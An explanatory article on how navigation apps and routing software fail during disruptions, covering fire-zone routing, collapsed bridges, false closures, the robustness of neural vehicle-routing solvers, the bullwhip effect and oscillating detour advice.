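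During the Skirball Fire, navigation apps were missing a closure report. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) describes how the city's transportation department put closures from officers in the field through several checks before they reached Waze. The department didn't work with Google Maps, which took some alerts from Waze. Nobody sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zones.

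It is less clear how many drivers the apps put in danger. In Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*, a police information officer said the department wasn't aware of any specific incidents. Another officer said in CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017) that police were not telling people to stop using the apps, only to take care near the fires.

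### Can an emptied road look fast?

In a city council motion two days after the fire, Councilman Koretz (2017) said the apps recommended streets in evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic". LAist called this explanation possible, but neither Koretz nor LAist had routing records to support it.

Google's documentation for its Roads Management Insights product makes the explanation plausible. According to the documentation, Google relies more heavily on historical data for roads with few live signals. Suppose a canyon road normally takes 10 minutes, or 7 when it is nearly empty, while the jammed main road takes 40. If a few cars are still moving freely through the canyon, the live estimate is 7 minutes. If everyone has fled and no phones are left on the road, the estimate falls back on the historical 10. A program that minimizes travel time chooses the canyon in both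 cases, even when the canyon looks no faster than usual.

The travel-time forecast might have been correct, in that a car could have covered the distance in 7 minutes. The program had no information that the road was closed or on fire, and a better speed forecast would not have supplied it. This is an inference from recent documentation of a different Google product, and Waze may have worked differently in 2017.

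Vehicle counts can help distinguish an emptied road from a quiet one. If 60 phones an hour normally pass at random moments, the chance that none passes in a given ten minutes is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so a gap that long strongly suggests that something has happened. On a lane where two phones an hour normally pass, the chance of a full hour without any is e⁻², or about 14%. Counting phones could therefore reveal an evacuation within minutes on a busy road but would take much longer on many mountain roads. In 2017 Google told CBS News that it used both algorithms and manual methods to account for closures, but it did not explain what the algorithms were designed to detect.

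ABC7's *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic* reports that navigation apps sent drivers where they shouldn't have gone during the 2019 Getty and Palisades fires, and that the city council, still looking for a solution, had asked the city attorney how to work with the app companies.

### Bridges that had already collapsed

On November 24, 2024, three men on their way to a wedding near Bareilly, in northern India, died when their car fell from a damaged bridge into the Ramganga river. They were following Google Maps. According to a local police officer cited in The Week's *UP 3 killed as car falls into Ramganga river from under-construction bridge* (2024), floods earlier that year had destroyed part of the bridge, and the navigation data didn't show the change. He also blamed the lack of barriers and warning signs.

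A later report, Dainik Jagran's *याद है गूगल मैप वाला वो हादसा?*, dates the damage a year earlier, to a 2023 flood that washed away the approach road on one side and stopped traffic over the bridge. Whichever date is right, the map had been wrong for months. This was a failure to update the map, and no prediction of traffic or travel time could have made the route safe. Google removed the route four days after the deaths, according to ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident*, and the road department built a wall across the entrance.

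The initial police complaint named four road-department engineers and mentioned a Google regional manager. Two years later, police have charged only one junior engineer and cleared the other three, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports. The trial has not begun, so no court has decided who was responsible.

Philip Paxson drowned on September 30, 2022, when his car went off a bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, that had partly collapsed in 2013. His family sued Google for negligence, claiming that Google Maps directed him there and that the company already knew of the collapse, Schoenbaum (2023) reported. The court filing includes emails from a resident who had reported the bridge through the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020. Google confirmed in November 2020 that it had received her report and was reviewing the change.

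The emails are evidence that a warning reached Google, but the family claims that it took no further action. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. As in Bareilly, the physical warning was also missing. Mahoning Matters reports that barricades normally blocked the bridge but were absent that night after vandalism. The suit also names the private owners of the road, according to *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a statement from the family's lawyers, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky.

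The cause is less certain in other cases. BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* describes two doctors who drove into a river in Kerala in 2023. Police said the doctors were following Google Maps and warned people not to rely on it too much when roads were flooded. The map may have been wrong, or it may have correctly shown a road that was under water.

### Detours onto unsuitable roads

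Drivers can get into trouble even when a closure is reported accurately, because navigation systems reroute them onto smaller roads that fewer people monitor. After a major road closed in Coldstream, British Columbia, Google Maps reportedly directed drivers to a snow-covered road that was also closed, and some got stuck in muddy fields. The details are uncertain because they come from an article on the car website Supercar Blondie, *Canadian authorities warn drivers to be careful using Google Maps*.

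In November 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but an Arizona sheriff issued another warning about the app in the summer of 2026, according to *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026). Lau writes that Google's routing accounts for whether a road is paved and is less likely to choose rough roads. In the Mojave case, either the road's surface was recorded wrongly or the time saved outweighed the penalty for a rough road.

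### Roads wrongly marked as closed

In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, the map instead showed closures that didn't exist. In September 2026, Google Maps marked part of the A9 in Scotland as closed when it was open. Drivers, including some in motorhomes and at least one in a coach, followed its detour onto a single-track road with no passing places. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* reports that the traffic trapped residents of three villages from Friday to Monday, and that a ten-minute drive between two of them took one woman about 45 minutes. Residents worried that an ambulance couldn't get through. deCourville (2026), in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*, also describes days of traffic problems.

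Google attributed the false closures to a technical problem and gave no further detail. After a similar episode in Germany in May 2025, it said its traffic information came from public authorities, outside suppliers and users, but did not say which was at fault. In March 2026, another false closure diverted morning traffic from Germany's A3 motorway onto local roads near Wiesbaden. Police confirmed the motorway had been open all along, according to Večernji list's *Tisuće vozača skrenulo s autoceste zbog jedne pogreške*.

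These were errors in the closure data too, and there is no evidence that a learned forecast caused them. A closure normally removes a road from the route search, so its predicted speed no longer matters. Live speeds could still serve as a check, since phones moving along the A9 at normal speed would have been good evidence that the road was open.

Google doesn't always fix map errors when it is told about them. British Columbia's transportation ministry noted at least four Google Maps errors about its highways within about a month, according to CTV News' *Google Maps incorrectly suggests weeks-long closure on major B.C. highway*. One showed Highway 5 as blocked until the end of August. The ministry had posted weeks earlier that it had told the company about errors on that highway "to no avail".

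### How closures reach the map

Navigation services learn of closures from public agencies and from drivers. Agencies have the authority to close roads and usually know when they will reopen. Since July 2026, agencies that use the mapping software ArcGIS have been able to send closures to Google Maps and Waze through a programme called Waze for Cities. More than 100 communities contribute closures through the software's sharing scheme, according to Mitchell's *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*. The connection removes a technical obstacle, but staff must still enter each closure, and a fire can spread too quickly for the checks that Los Angeles used in 2017.

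Many places have no such feed. Ashish Nair, a former Google Maps employee, told the BBC that India, unlike Singapore, has no system for logging road changes in a form that apps can use. Google therefore depends more on the millions of complaints it gets from users. Nair said it gives priority to complaints about busy roads and those that authorities have confirmed, and a map operator then checks satellite images, street photographs and government notices. A collapsed rural bridge is likely to get low priority, since locals already avoid it and few people are left to complain.

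Drivers can report a crash or a blocked road within seconds. Google Maps then asks other people who pass the spot whether the problem is still there, and the report expires if nobody confirms it, according to Fakti.bg's *Google Maps has started showing non-existent accidents*. Google can also hide new reports from an account that submits too many. Users can suggest map edits to fix lasting errors, such as a road that no longer exists, but Google accepts them only in some countries.

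A system that relies on drivers to confirm reports works best on roads with traffic. During the Skirball fire, one user complained that Waze wouldn't let him mark the freeway as closed because he wasn't in the area. Once police have evacuated a neighbourhood, hardly anyone is there to file a report or confirm an earlier one, so a correct report could expire while the road is still closed.

Keeping reports for longer causes other problems. According to *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026), a fault in October 2026 left old reports on Google Maps for hours or even days, especially around Chicago. Some areas appeared to have accidents on almost every road, so it was hard for drivers to tell which were real.

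## Do neural route planners work on problems unlike those they trained on?

A road closure can force a delivery firm to redo the plan for its whole fleet. A neural routing solver can produce a new plan within seconds, but the quality of that plan depends partly on how closely the day's routing problem resembles the ones the solver trained on. In most published work, those training problems are sets of random points in a square.

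### The vehicle routing problem

In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, each vehicle can carry only a limited load. A valid plan keeps to that limit, visits every customer exactly once and brings each vehicle back to the depot. The best plan is the valid one with the shortest total distance.

Time windows give each customer an earliest and a latest delivery time. If a bakery accepts deliveries between 7:00 and 8:00, a van that arrives at 6:40 has to wait 20 minutes, and a plan that gets it there at 8:05 is invalid.

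### Building a route one stop at a time

*Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a neural route planner. The encoder turns each customer's location and order size into a list of numbers that also reflects the other customers. The decoder combines these lists with the van's position, its remaining capacity and the customers already served, then gives each possible next stop a probability. The program picks a stop, updates the van's state and repeats until the plan covers every customer. Returning to the depot ends one route and starts the next.

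The program sets the probability of any move that would break the rules to zero, a step called masking. In *TRCM* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the mask removes customers already served and customers whose orders no longer fit in the van. A van with room for three more crates can't go to a customer who ordered five, however unfamiliar the problem is. An unfamiliar problem therefore tends to make routes longer without overloading any van.

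Masking checks only the next move, though, which matters when vehicles are scarce. Suppose a firm has three vans that each hold 10 crates, with three orders of 6 crates and three of 4. The orders fit exactly if each van takes one of each size. But the mask also allows the solver to put two of the 4-crate orders in the first van. No other order then fits there, and one of the 6-crate orders will need a fourth trip.

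POMO, a solver from 2020 that many later studies build on, learns by trial and error. It makes many complete plans for each practice problem, each beginning with a different customer. It then compares every plan with the average:

change in the network ∝ (average length − plan's length) × ∇ log p(plan).

Here p(plan) is the product of the probabilities of the plan's choices, and ∇ log p(plan) is the direction of change that makes the plan more likely. If three plans are 20, 22 and 24 km long, training makes the choices in the first more likely and those in the third less likely.

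In *MixRoute*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a modified version of POMO on 65 million random problems, which took about 91 hours on one graphics card. Each problem had 100 customers scattered evenly over a square, orders of 1 to 9 units and vans that held 50 units. A van could therefore serve about ten customers per route, so the solver was not trained on routes with forty customers.

### Disruptions as changes to the problem

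Yi and colleagues tested solvers in 179 settings that differ from these training problems. The table lists common disruptions alongside the most similar of those tests.

| Disruption | Change in the routing problem | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Households stock up, or only small vans are available | Orders grow relative to capacity | Capacity of 20 instead of 50 |
| Businesses cut their orders | Orders shrink relative to capacity | Capacities from 80 to 250 |
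| Orders come mostly from one district | Customers cluster | Clustered layouts |
| Shops shorten their receiving hours | Time windows narrow or move | Seven time-window settings |
| Drivers are ill | The number of routes has a limit | None |
| Roads close or traffic slows | Travel times change | None |

The solver receives each order only as a fraction of the van's capacity, so changes in order size and van size can be measured on the same scale. Cutting the capacity from 50 to 20 has the same effect on the solver's input as multiplying every order by 2.5, and raising it from 50 to 250 has the same effect as dividing every order by 5.

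The benchmark covers changes in customer location much more thoroughly than the other disruptions. Of its 179 settings, 162 change only the locations, five change the mix of order sizes, five change the capacity and seven change the time windows.

### How much longer the routes became

The table gives optimality gaps for three solvers on problems with 100 customers. MixRoute is Yi and colleagues' modified POMO. The last column gives results for a solver that Luo and colleagues (2025) trained on problems with varying capacities and time windows. Yi and colleagues included it in their comparison.

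| Test | POMO | MixRoute | Luo and colleagues' solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in POMO's training | −0.93% | −1.03% | 0.69% |
| Most customers in one cluster | 7.55% | 2.44% | 3.40% |
| Customers in a thin ring around the depot | 43.25% | −3.26% | −1.39% |
| Customers on two narrow strips, split 25 to 75 | 50.55% | 1.57% | 3.66% |
| Other mixes of order sizes, average | 1.49% | 1.24% | 2.59% |
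| Capacity 20 | 3.88% | 2.47% | 1.97% |
| Capacity 80 | 1.98% | 1.31% | 2.75% |
| Capacity 120 | 5.86% | 2.66% | 1.58% |
| Capacity 200 | 18.04% | 5.13% | 0.11% |
| Capacity 250 | 27.46% | 8.75% | 0.82% |

A negative gap means the solver's routes were shorter than the reference routes, so the reference routes can't have been optimal. They came from the classical solver LKH-3, which Yi and colleagues stopped after 100 trials. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, compared POMO with a stronger classical solver, HGS, on the same kind of problem and found that POMO's routes were 1.2% longer. POMO probably isn't better than a good classical solver, even on problems like those it trained on.

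LKH-3, the reference solver, can also do worse on unusual problems. MixRoute's gap of −3.26% on the thin ring suggests that LKH-3 did poorly there in the time it had. Still, a rise in the gap from −0.93% to 43% or 50% is far too large for changes in LKH-3's performance to explain.

POMO did worst when customers were laid out in odd shapes, such as a thin ring or two narrow strips, which few delivery areas resemble. On evenly spread rings, its gap stayed between −0.3% and −0.6%. The gap rose to 7.55% when most customers were in one cluster, a test closer to a real disruption, such as a flood that leaves one town in need of supplies. Changing the mix of order sizes while keeping them between 1 and 9 did little harm to its results.

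Van capacity mattered more. POMO performed fairly well with small vans but badly with large ones, whose routes are several times longer than any it was trained on. A firm would face the same problem if its customers suddenly ordered much less, because each van could then serve many more of them.

Yi and colleagues report an average gap under changed capacity of 8.34% for POMO and 3.36% for MixRoute. Weighting the five capacity results equally gives higher averages of 11.4% and 4.1%. The published figures pool all the problems, which probably gives more weight to small capacities, since small vans need many trips and so have longer total routes. The researchers trained MixRoute four times from scratch and got pooled gaps from 3.36% to 4.05%, so the published figure is the best of the four.

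### One design choice caused much of the weakness

MixRoute changes how POMO rescales its internal numbers. Like many networks, POMO repeatedly adjusts these numbers to a standard mean and spread, which keeps training stable. It does this separately for each problem, so if every order shrinks to a fifth of its usual size, the rescaling can remove much of the evidence of the change.

MixRoute calculates three kinds of rescaling and learns how to weight them for each customer. One works within a problem, as in POMO, another within each customer's list of numbers, and the third across a batch of problems. Yi and colleagues found that when the problem changed, the network's average internal state moved far more in MixRoute than in POMO. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because POMO's rescaling keeps that average nearly constant by design. The researchers treat the pattern as descriptive,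 not as proof of a cause.

Swapping the rescaling method is a better test. When Yi and colleagues gave POMO only the batch version, its average gap on the shifted problems fell from 3.17% to 1.06%. Mixing all three versions reduced the gap to 0.88%, and removing rescaling reduced it to 1.41%. Much of POMO's gap on unfamiliar problems therefore came from one replaceable component, so its results are a poor guide to what neural solvers in general can do.

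### Changed time windows

The repair, MixRoute, made results worse in one test, which changed the width of the time windows. POMO's gap rose from 3.57% on familiar problems to 7.73%, while MixRoute's rose from 3.19% to 12.55%. This is a large exception to Yi and colleagues' statement that MixRoute improves on POMO across almost all the shifts.

The width test averages results across three settings: very tight windows, very loose ones, and an even mix of the two. So it doesn't show whether MixRoute fails when shops shorten their receiving hours or when they extend them.

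The reference for these problems was the classical solver HGS, limited to ten seconds, because another classical solver, LKH-3, found no valid plan for a considerable share of them. Classical solvers can therefore fail on hard problems too, at least when given little computing time. Luo and colleagues' solver was 19% worse than HGS on the ordinary time-window problems but 4.7% better when deliveries bunched at particular times of day, most likely because HGS needed more than ten seconds for the bunched deliveries.

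### Training for the expected change

Luo and colleagues trained their solver on varying capacities, and its gap stayed below 3% at every capacity in the table. On ordinary problems it did worse than POMO, with a gap of 0.69% against −0.93%. A firm that expects its order sizes to swing might accept routes 1.6% longer on normal days to avoid gaps of 18% or 27% on bad ones.

Training on one kind of change does not reliably help with another. AMDKD-POMO, a version of POMO trained on several customer layouts, had a smaller gap than MixRoute (1.43% against 2.74%) when nearly all the customers were in one corner of the map. On problems with changed order sizes, its gap was 1.87%, which was worse than ordinary POMO's.

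Miao and colleagues argue that solvers trained on several layouts generalise only to those layouts. Their own system trains on evenly spread, clustered and mixed layouts, and shifts the balance during training towards the more informative ones. It also picks the most suitable of several modules for each new problem. MixRoute is evidence against the wider assumption that a solver needs varied training. It trained only on evenly spread customers but had a lower average gap than the solvers with varied training that Yi and colleagues tested.

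Jian and colleagues tested another change that firms constantly face, in which the same customers order different amounts. They made 500 versions of one map by reassigning the orders among its customers. Adding a component that predicts which customers belong on the same route made the length of POMO's plans vary less across these versions. On standard problems with 100 customers, it reduced the gap only slightly, from 2.11% to 1.99%.

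### Results on public problem libraries

Researchers also test solvers on public collections of routing problems that they didn't generate themselves. On CVRPLIB, a library with problems of 15 to 1,000 stops, Yi and colleagues found average gaps to the best known routes of 11.80% for POMO and 7.94% for MixRoute. These gaps aren't comparable with the figures against LKH-3, which use a different baseline. They also reflect unfamiliar problem sizes as well as an unfamiliar source, because both solvers had trained only on problems with 100 customers.

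Ba and colleagues found much larger drops in performance on the travelling salesman problem. On random cities like those in its training, the solver GenSCO produced tours within 0.0003% of the length of LKH-3's. On 68 public problems with fewer than 1,000 cities, its tours were 14.6% longer than the best known. Taking cities in random order and inserting each where it adds the least distance gave tours 10.6% longer. On problems with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, GenSCO's tours were 35.5% longer than the best known, which was worse than always going to the nearest unvisited city.

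GenSCO's results dropped partly because Ba and colleagues let it refine its tours with a classical improvement step on random cities but not on the public problems. But many other solvers also lost most of their advantage. BQ's gap rose from 0.35% on random problems with 100 cities to 5.0% on the smaller public problems and 19.0% on the middle group.

Some solvers failed outright, which would be worse for a dispatcher than a long route. Ba and colleagues counted a solver as failing if it ran out of memory, took more than ten hours or produced a tour more than twice the best known length. By that standard, Fast T2T gave a usable answer to only 45 of the 69 smaller problems.

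DRHG, the best neural solver, repeatedly rebuilds parts of a tour. Its gap was only 0.10% on the smaller problems and 1.5% on the middle group. It took about 13 minutes on average for each of the smaller problems, while LKH-3 reached a gap of almost zero in eight seconds.

### Searching for the worst case

Before these broad benchmarks, researchers looked for weaknesses with adversarial tests, in which a program searches for small changes that make a solver fail. These tests are useful even if nobody is attacking the delivery firm, because they can find problems that random testing would miss.

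Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, added stops to travelling salesman problems in places chosen to mislead the solver. They had to know the best tour for the altered problem without solving it again. Inserting a new stop Z between neighbours P and Q adds a distance of

d(P,Z) + d(Z,Q) − d(P,Q).

If P and Q are consecutive stops on the best tour, 10 km apart, and a new stop Z is 6 km from each, inserting Z between them adds 2 km. If inserting Z anywhere else would add more, the new best tour is the old one with Z between P and Q. When five such stops were added to 20-stop problems, a neural solver called ConvTSP produced tours more than 2% longer than the best ones, which is about as bad as a simple hand-made rule does on unaltered problems.

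Zhou and colleagues' 2024 tests produced far larger failures. Their program repeatedly moved each customer in the direction it calculated would make POMO's route worse. POMO's average gap rose from 0.14% to 35.8% on problems with 100 customers, and from 0.74% to 63.5% with 200. LKH-3 stayed within 0.005% of the optimum on the altered problems, so the changes hadn't made them unusually hard to solve.

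In adversarial training, the solver also trains on problems altered to make it perform poorly. The table shows gaps on ordinary 100-stop problems and on problems altered to make the original POMO perform poorly.

| Solver | Salesman, ordinary | Salesman, altered | Capacitated, ordinary | Capacitated, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.14% | 35.80% | 1.21% | 3.98% |
| One model, adversarial training | 0.37% | 0.39% | 1.46% | 0.88% |
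| Three models, adversarial training | 0.26% | 0.30% | 1.26% | 0.77% |
| Three models trained together | 0.12% | 0.24% | 1.07% | 0.73% |

With one model, the training almost eliminated the failures but made ordinary routes slightly longer. Geisler and colleagues had argued that this trade-off is avoidable in principle, because every routing problem has a definite best answer and a sufficiently capable network could learn to find it both for ordinary problems and for those that cause failures. Zhou and colleagues' results fit that argument. The trade-off shrank when they used three models and kept the best route for each problem, and it disappeared when they trained the three together, with another network assigning practice problems to each. Using three models takes about three times as much computing for every plan.

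Training a route planner against worst-case inputs does not necessarily protect it against a storm or a lockdown. On two customer layouts that were not generated by an attack, adversarial training of a single model raised POMO's gap from 0.47% to 0.64% and from 0.24% to 0.36%. The three models trained together lowered the gaps to 0.19% and 0.08%.

### Can a firm's regular customers give neural solvers an edge?

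All the training described so far used a new random map for each problem, but delivery firms visit many of the same addresses repeatedly. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, argue that random maps lack patterns that neural solvers could learn. They simulated a fixed set of customers, drew 100 of them for each day's problem, and trained solvers on thousands of these days.

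Neural solvers beat HGS on one of the seven sets of capacitated problems, in which half the customers were clustered, half were scattered, and all orders were the same size. With 50 seconds per problem, POMO's routes were 3.9% shorter than those of HGS, and routes from a version of POMO with an added search were 4.2% shorter. On the other six sets, HGS beat every neural solver at every time limit.

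Recurring customers may not explain why the neural solvers won. In the set where they won, each day's 100 customers came from a pool of 10,000, so each customer appeared on about one day in a hundred. Thyssens and colleagues also built a set with the same kind of map but a pool of only 200, so each customer appeared on about half the days. Familiarity with the customers should have helped more there, but POMO's routes were 1.3% longer than those of HGS. A POMO trained in the usual way, on fresh maps, did better on that set than one trained on the recurring customers.

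The win is also surprisingly large. Ba and colleagues tested HGS on public problems with fewer than 1,000 customers, most of them from a collection whose design Thyssens and colleagues borrowed for this set. HGS came within 0.29% of the best known routes, which leaves very little room for another solver to be 4% better. HGS may have had unusual trouble with this set, or something in the setup may have hurt its performance.

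Even if the advantage is real, it might not last through a disruption. Thyssens and colleagues tested each solver only on new days drawn from the same customers as its training, and they expect that making a solver more robust in general would somewhat worsen its performance on familiar problems. In a lockdown, restaurants stop ordering and households start, so the addresses, the order sizes and where customers cluster all change at once. In Yi and colleagues' tests, POMO's gap rose by almost seven percentage points when only the capacity changed, from 50 to 120. A loss of that size would more than cancel a 4% advantage. The two studies trained POMO differently, so this only illustrates the risk and doesn't predict its size, but a firm could test its own solver on days with, say, half the regular customers replaced.

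### From benchmark gaps to delivery costs

An 8% gap in route length adds about 20 minutes to the day of a driver who spends four of eight hours on the road and the rest loading, parking and carrying parcels. That might raise delivery costs by much less than 8%, or it might make the driver miss the last two customers before closing time.

Neural solvers are faster, which could matter when a dispatcher has to replan several times in a morning. MixRoute averaged about four seconds per family of tests on the time-window problems, compared with 764 seconds for HGS. But classical solvers are already quick on problems the size of most benchmarks. HGS solved Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 ordinary 100-customer problems in 6.6 minutes, or 0.4 seconds each, so the difference would hardly matter to a single depot.

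Most of these tests also measure distance in a straight line. A closed bridge can turn a 1 km trip into 15 km without moving either customer, and rearranging customers on a flat map can't reproduce that. Yi and colleagues ran one test with distances that differ by direction, as on one-way streets, and MixRoute did slightly better than the solver it was based on. But their method of generating distances made all the problems much alike, so they varied only the order sizes.

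When travel times are uncertain, the shortest plan may not be the best one. Suppose one plan takes 60 minutes and reaches its last customer five minutes before the window closes, while another takes 63 minutes, a gap of 5%, and arrives with half an hour to spare. If traffic adds ten minutes, only the second plan reaches that customer in time. A classical solver that minimizes distance would also choose the first plan, so its lower gap would be no advantage on such a day.

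The benchmark problems also start with every van at the depot. When a road closes at noon, the vans are already out, each partly loaded with goods for particular customers. Replanning from there is a different problem, so a solver's gap on full-day plans may be a poor predictor of how well it would replan.

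## Can forecasts and route advice make a disruption worse?

The routing tests above assume that a solver's choice of route doesn't affect travel times. That is accurate enough for one depot's vans, but a navigation service that guides much of a city's traffic can jam the road it recommends. Similarly, a shop that orders more stock because of a forecast changes the demand its supplier sees. Both effects can make a disruption worse.

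### How a surge grows along the supply chain

Suppose a shop sells 100 cases of pasta a week and deliveries take two weeks. It forecasts demand as the average of the last four weeks, then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to two weeks of forecast demand, or 200 cases. One week, customers buy 140. The shop has to replace those 140 cases, but its forecast has also risen to 110 and its target to 220, so it orders 160, which is 60 more than usual even though demand rose by only 40. Four weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target returns to 200, and the shop orders only 80.

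The wholesaler sees the shop's order for 160 but not the sales behind it. Using the same rule, it orders 190, and its own supplier then orders 235. When the shop's order falls to 80, the wholesaler's falls to 40. Orders swing more widely at each stage, which is called the bullwhip effect. If the shop, wholesaler and supplier all averaged the last 20 weeks instead of the last four, their first orders would be 144, 148 and 153.

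Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, derived a minimum size for the effect when a shop uses a moving average and demand in one period is uncorrelated with demand in the next:

order variance / demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

L is the lead time and p is the number of periods in the average. Each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand, minus L/p times the demand that has just left the average. These two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the variance of orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand, which matches the expression above. Safety stock that depends on recent forecast errors can only increase this variance.

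With a lead time of 2 periods, the variance of orders is at least 1.22 times the variance of demand if the forecast averages the last 20 periods, and at least 2.5 times if it averages the last 4. Giving recent weeks more weight helps a forecast catch up with a lockdown, but it also amplifies swings in orders.

*The Bullwhip Effect*, a related book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, reports that sharing the shop's sales data with every supplier helps. The table applies the chapter's formulas to stages that each have a lead time of 2 and no safety stock.

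| Periods in the average | One stage | Three stages, each sees only orders | Three stages, all see customer sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | at least 15.6 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 1.22 | at least 1.82 | 1.78 |

Shared data nearly halve the amplification when the memory is short, and make almost no difference when it is long.

These formulas assume that the shop restocks to its target every period, that deliveries always take the same time, and that the shop can return surplus goods for free. According to the chapter, the free returns have little effect on the results. The formulas also assume that demand is uncorrelated from week to week, which matters more because in a panic one busy week tends to follow another. If the correlation between successive weeks is 0.9, the minimum for a 4-week average falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. On the other hand, the formulas ignore that suppliers in a shortage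 can't deliver everything on time and that buyers who expect rationing may order more than they need.

### Amplification in real and simulated supply chains

Procter & Gamble executives coined the term "bullwhip effect" after noticing that customers bought Pampers at a fairly steady rate while shops' orders to wholesalers fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more. This is evidence of amplification, but it doesn't show how much of it came from forecasting, because bulk orders and price promotions also cause it.

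The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 is similarly ambiguous. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, describes how a moderate rise in demand for home-working electronics led to panic orders and double bookings, then a glut. Buyers' fear of not getting chips could explain much of that, even if no forecast was faulty.

Arief also simulated a four-stage chip supply chain with lead times of 2 to 12 weeks. Order variance at the far end averaged 427 times the variance of customer demand, so the swings were about 21 times as large. In a two-stage chain for consumer goods, the variance ratio was only 2.5. Replaying 60 months of real chip sales through the four-stage model raised the ratio to about 66,000. The orders in that test were simulated, so the ratio doesn't measure what chip companies actually ordered.

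A learned forecaster made little difference in the simulation. The ratio was 428 with DeepAR, a neural network, and 446 with a ten-week moving average. But only the first stage used DeepAR, while the others kept averaging the last eight weeks of orders. *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (2026) argues that machine-learning forecasters pass on more volatility than necessary because they confuse brief shocks with lasting changes. Arief's simulation is too narrow to confirm or refute that.

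When each stage ordered more cautiously, to cover only 30% of the gap between its stock and its target, the ratio fell from 427 to 16, but the first stage was almost always behind on its deliveries.

Language models that place orders can add a different kind of instability. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, used the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide how much to order every week. Teams of agents running on the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower on average than student teams. But across 30 runs with identical customer demand, the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely, and increasingly as the weeks passed, while the retailer's hardly varied. With another model, GPT-5 mini, costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in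 the worst run.

Here the supply chain was amplifying the agents' own inconsistency, not a surge in demand. A majority vote over as many as 100 answers didn't help. A fixed budget for each agent cut GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25% because it prevented huge orders after a stockout. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that the ordinary bullwhip effect also appears in such teams, though their orders vary much less than those of human players.

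### When everyone takes the same detour

Suppose a landslide closes a road for several weeks and leaves 100 commuters with two detours, A and B. A detour takes 20 + 0.8n minutes when n commuters use it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. On the first morning, 60 people take A, which takes 68 minutes, and 40 take B, which takes 52. An app then starts sending everyone to whichever detour was faster the day before. On the second morning, all 100 take B, and the trip takes 100 minutes. On the third, they all take A, which also takes 100 minutes, and they keep switching each day until the landslide is cleared. The app measured every travel time correctly, but those times no longer applied once everyone followed its advice.

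Splitting the advice damps the swing. Suppose the app moves k percentage points of the traffic for each minute of difference between the roads. Every point above an even split adds 1.6 minutes to the difference, so

new imbalance = (1 − 1.6k) × old imbalance.

If k is 0.5, road A's share goes from 60% to 52% and then to 50.4%. If k is 1.25, it alternates between 60% and 40% indefinitely. If k is larger than that, the swings grow until everyone is on one road.

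An app that could predict the effect of its own advice would calculate that the two travel times are equal when drivers split evenly, and would send half of them each way on the first morning. But it would have to give different drivers different advice. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found in an experiment with the same travel-time formula that telling everyone how others will react can backfire.

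In one simulation, 50 AI agents, all running on the same small GPT model, chose between two roads for 60 rounds. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would see it and switch, so that road might become congested, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on one road to avoid a jam that never formed on the other, although any one of them could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

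Giving some agents different information from the rest worked better. Trips took 71 minutes in groups of 20 that received only yesterday's travel times, and 65 minutes when five of the 20 got the tip and warning instead.

Twelve groups of 20 people split almost evenly between the routes, whether they saw yesterday's travel times or the tip and warning. People react differently to the same message, so the traffic splits without planning. The extreme swings in the landslide example are therefore more likely when one piece of software chooses routes for many drivers than when drivers treat its advice as a suggestion.

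### App-guided traffic in real cities

In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Google researchers Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) estimated in a simulation that navigation app users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5% of their travel time. They used traffic data from the pandemic, when roads were quieter, and expected larger savings as congestion returned.

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers following routes from services including Google Maps and TomTom from 0% to 100%. At full adoption, traffic used between 4% and 14% fewer road segments than with no adoption. In heavy traffic in Rome, emissions fell at first, but at high adoption, routes from four services raised them to between 0.5% and 9.1% above the level without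 any navigation. In Milan, routes from Google Maps and TomTom's services still cut emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption, probably because they sent drivers to major roads that had been lightly used.

The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and could not react to jams as they formed. The simulation therefore shows how giving drivers similar advice concentrates traffic, but not whether live updates would cause or prevent swings in traffic.

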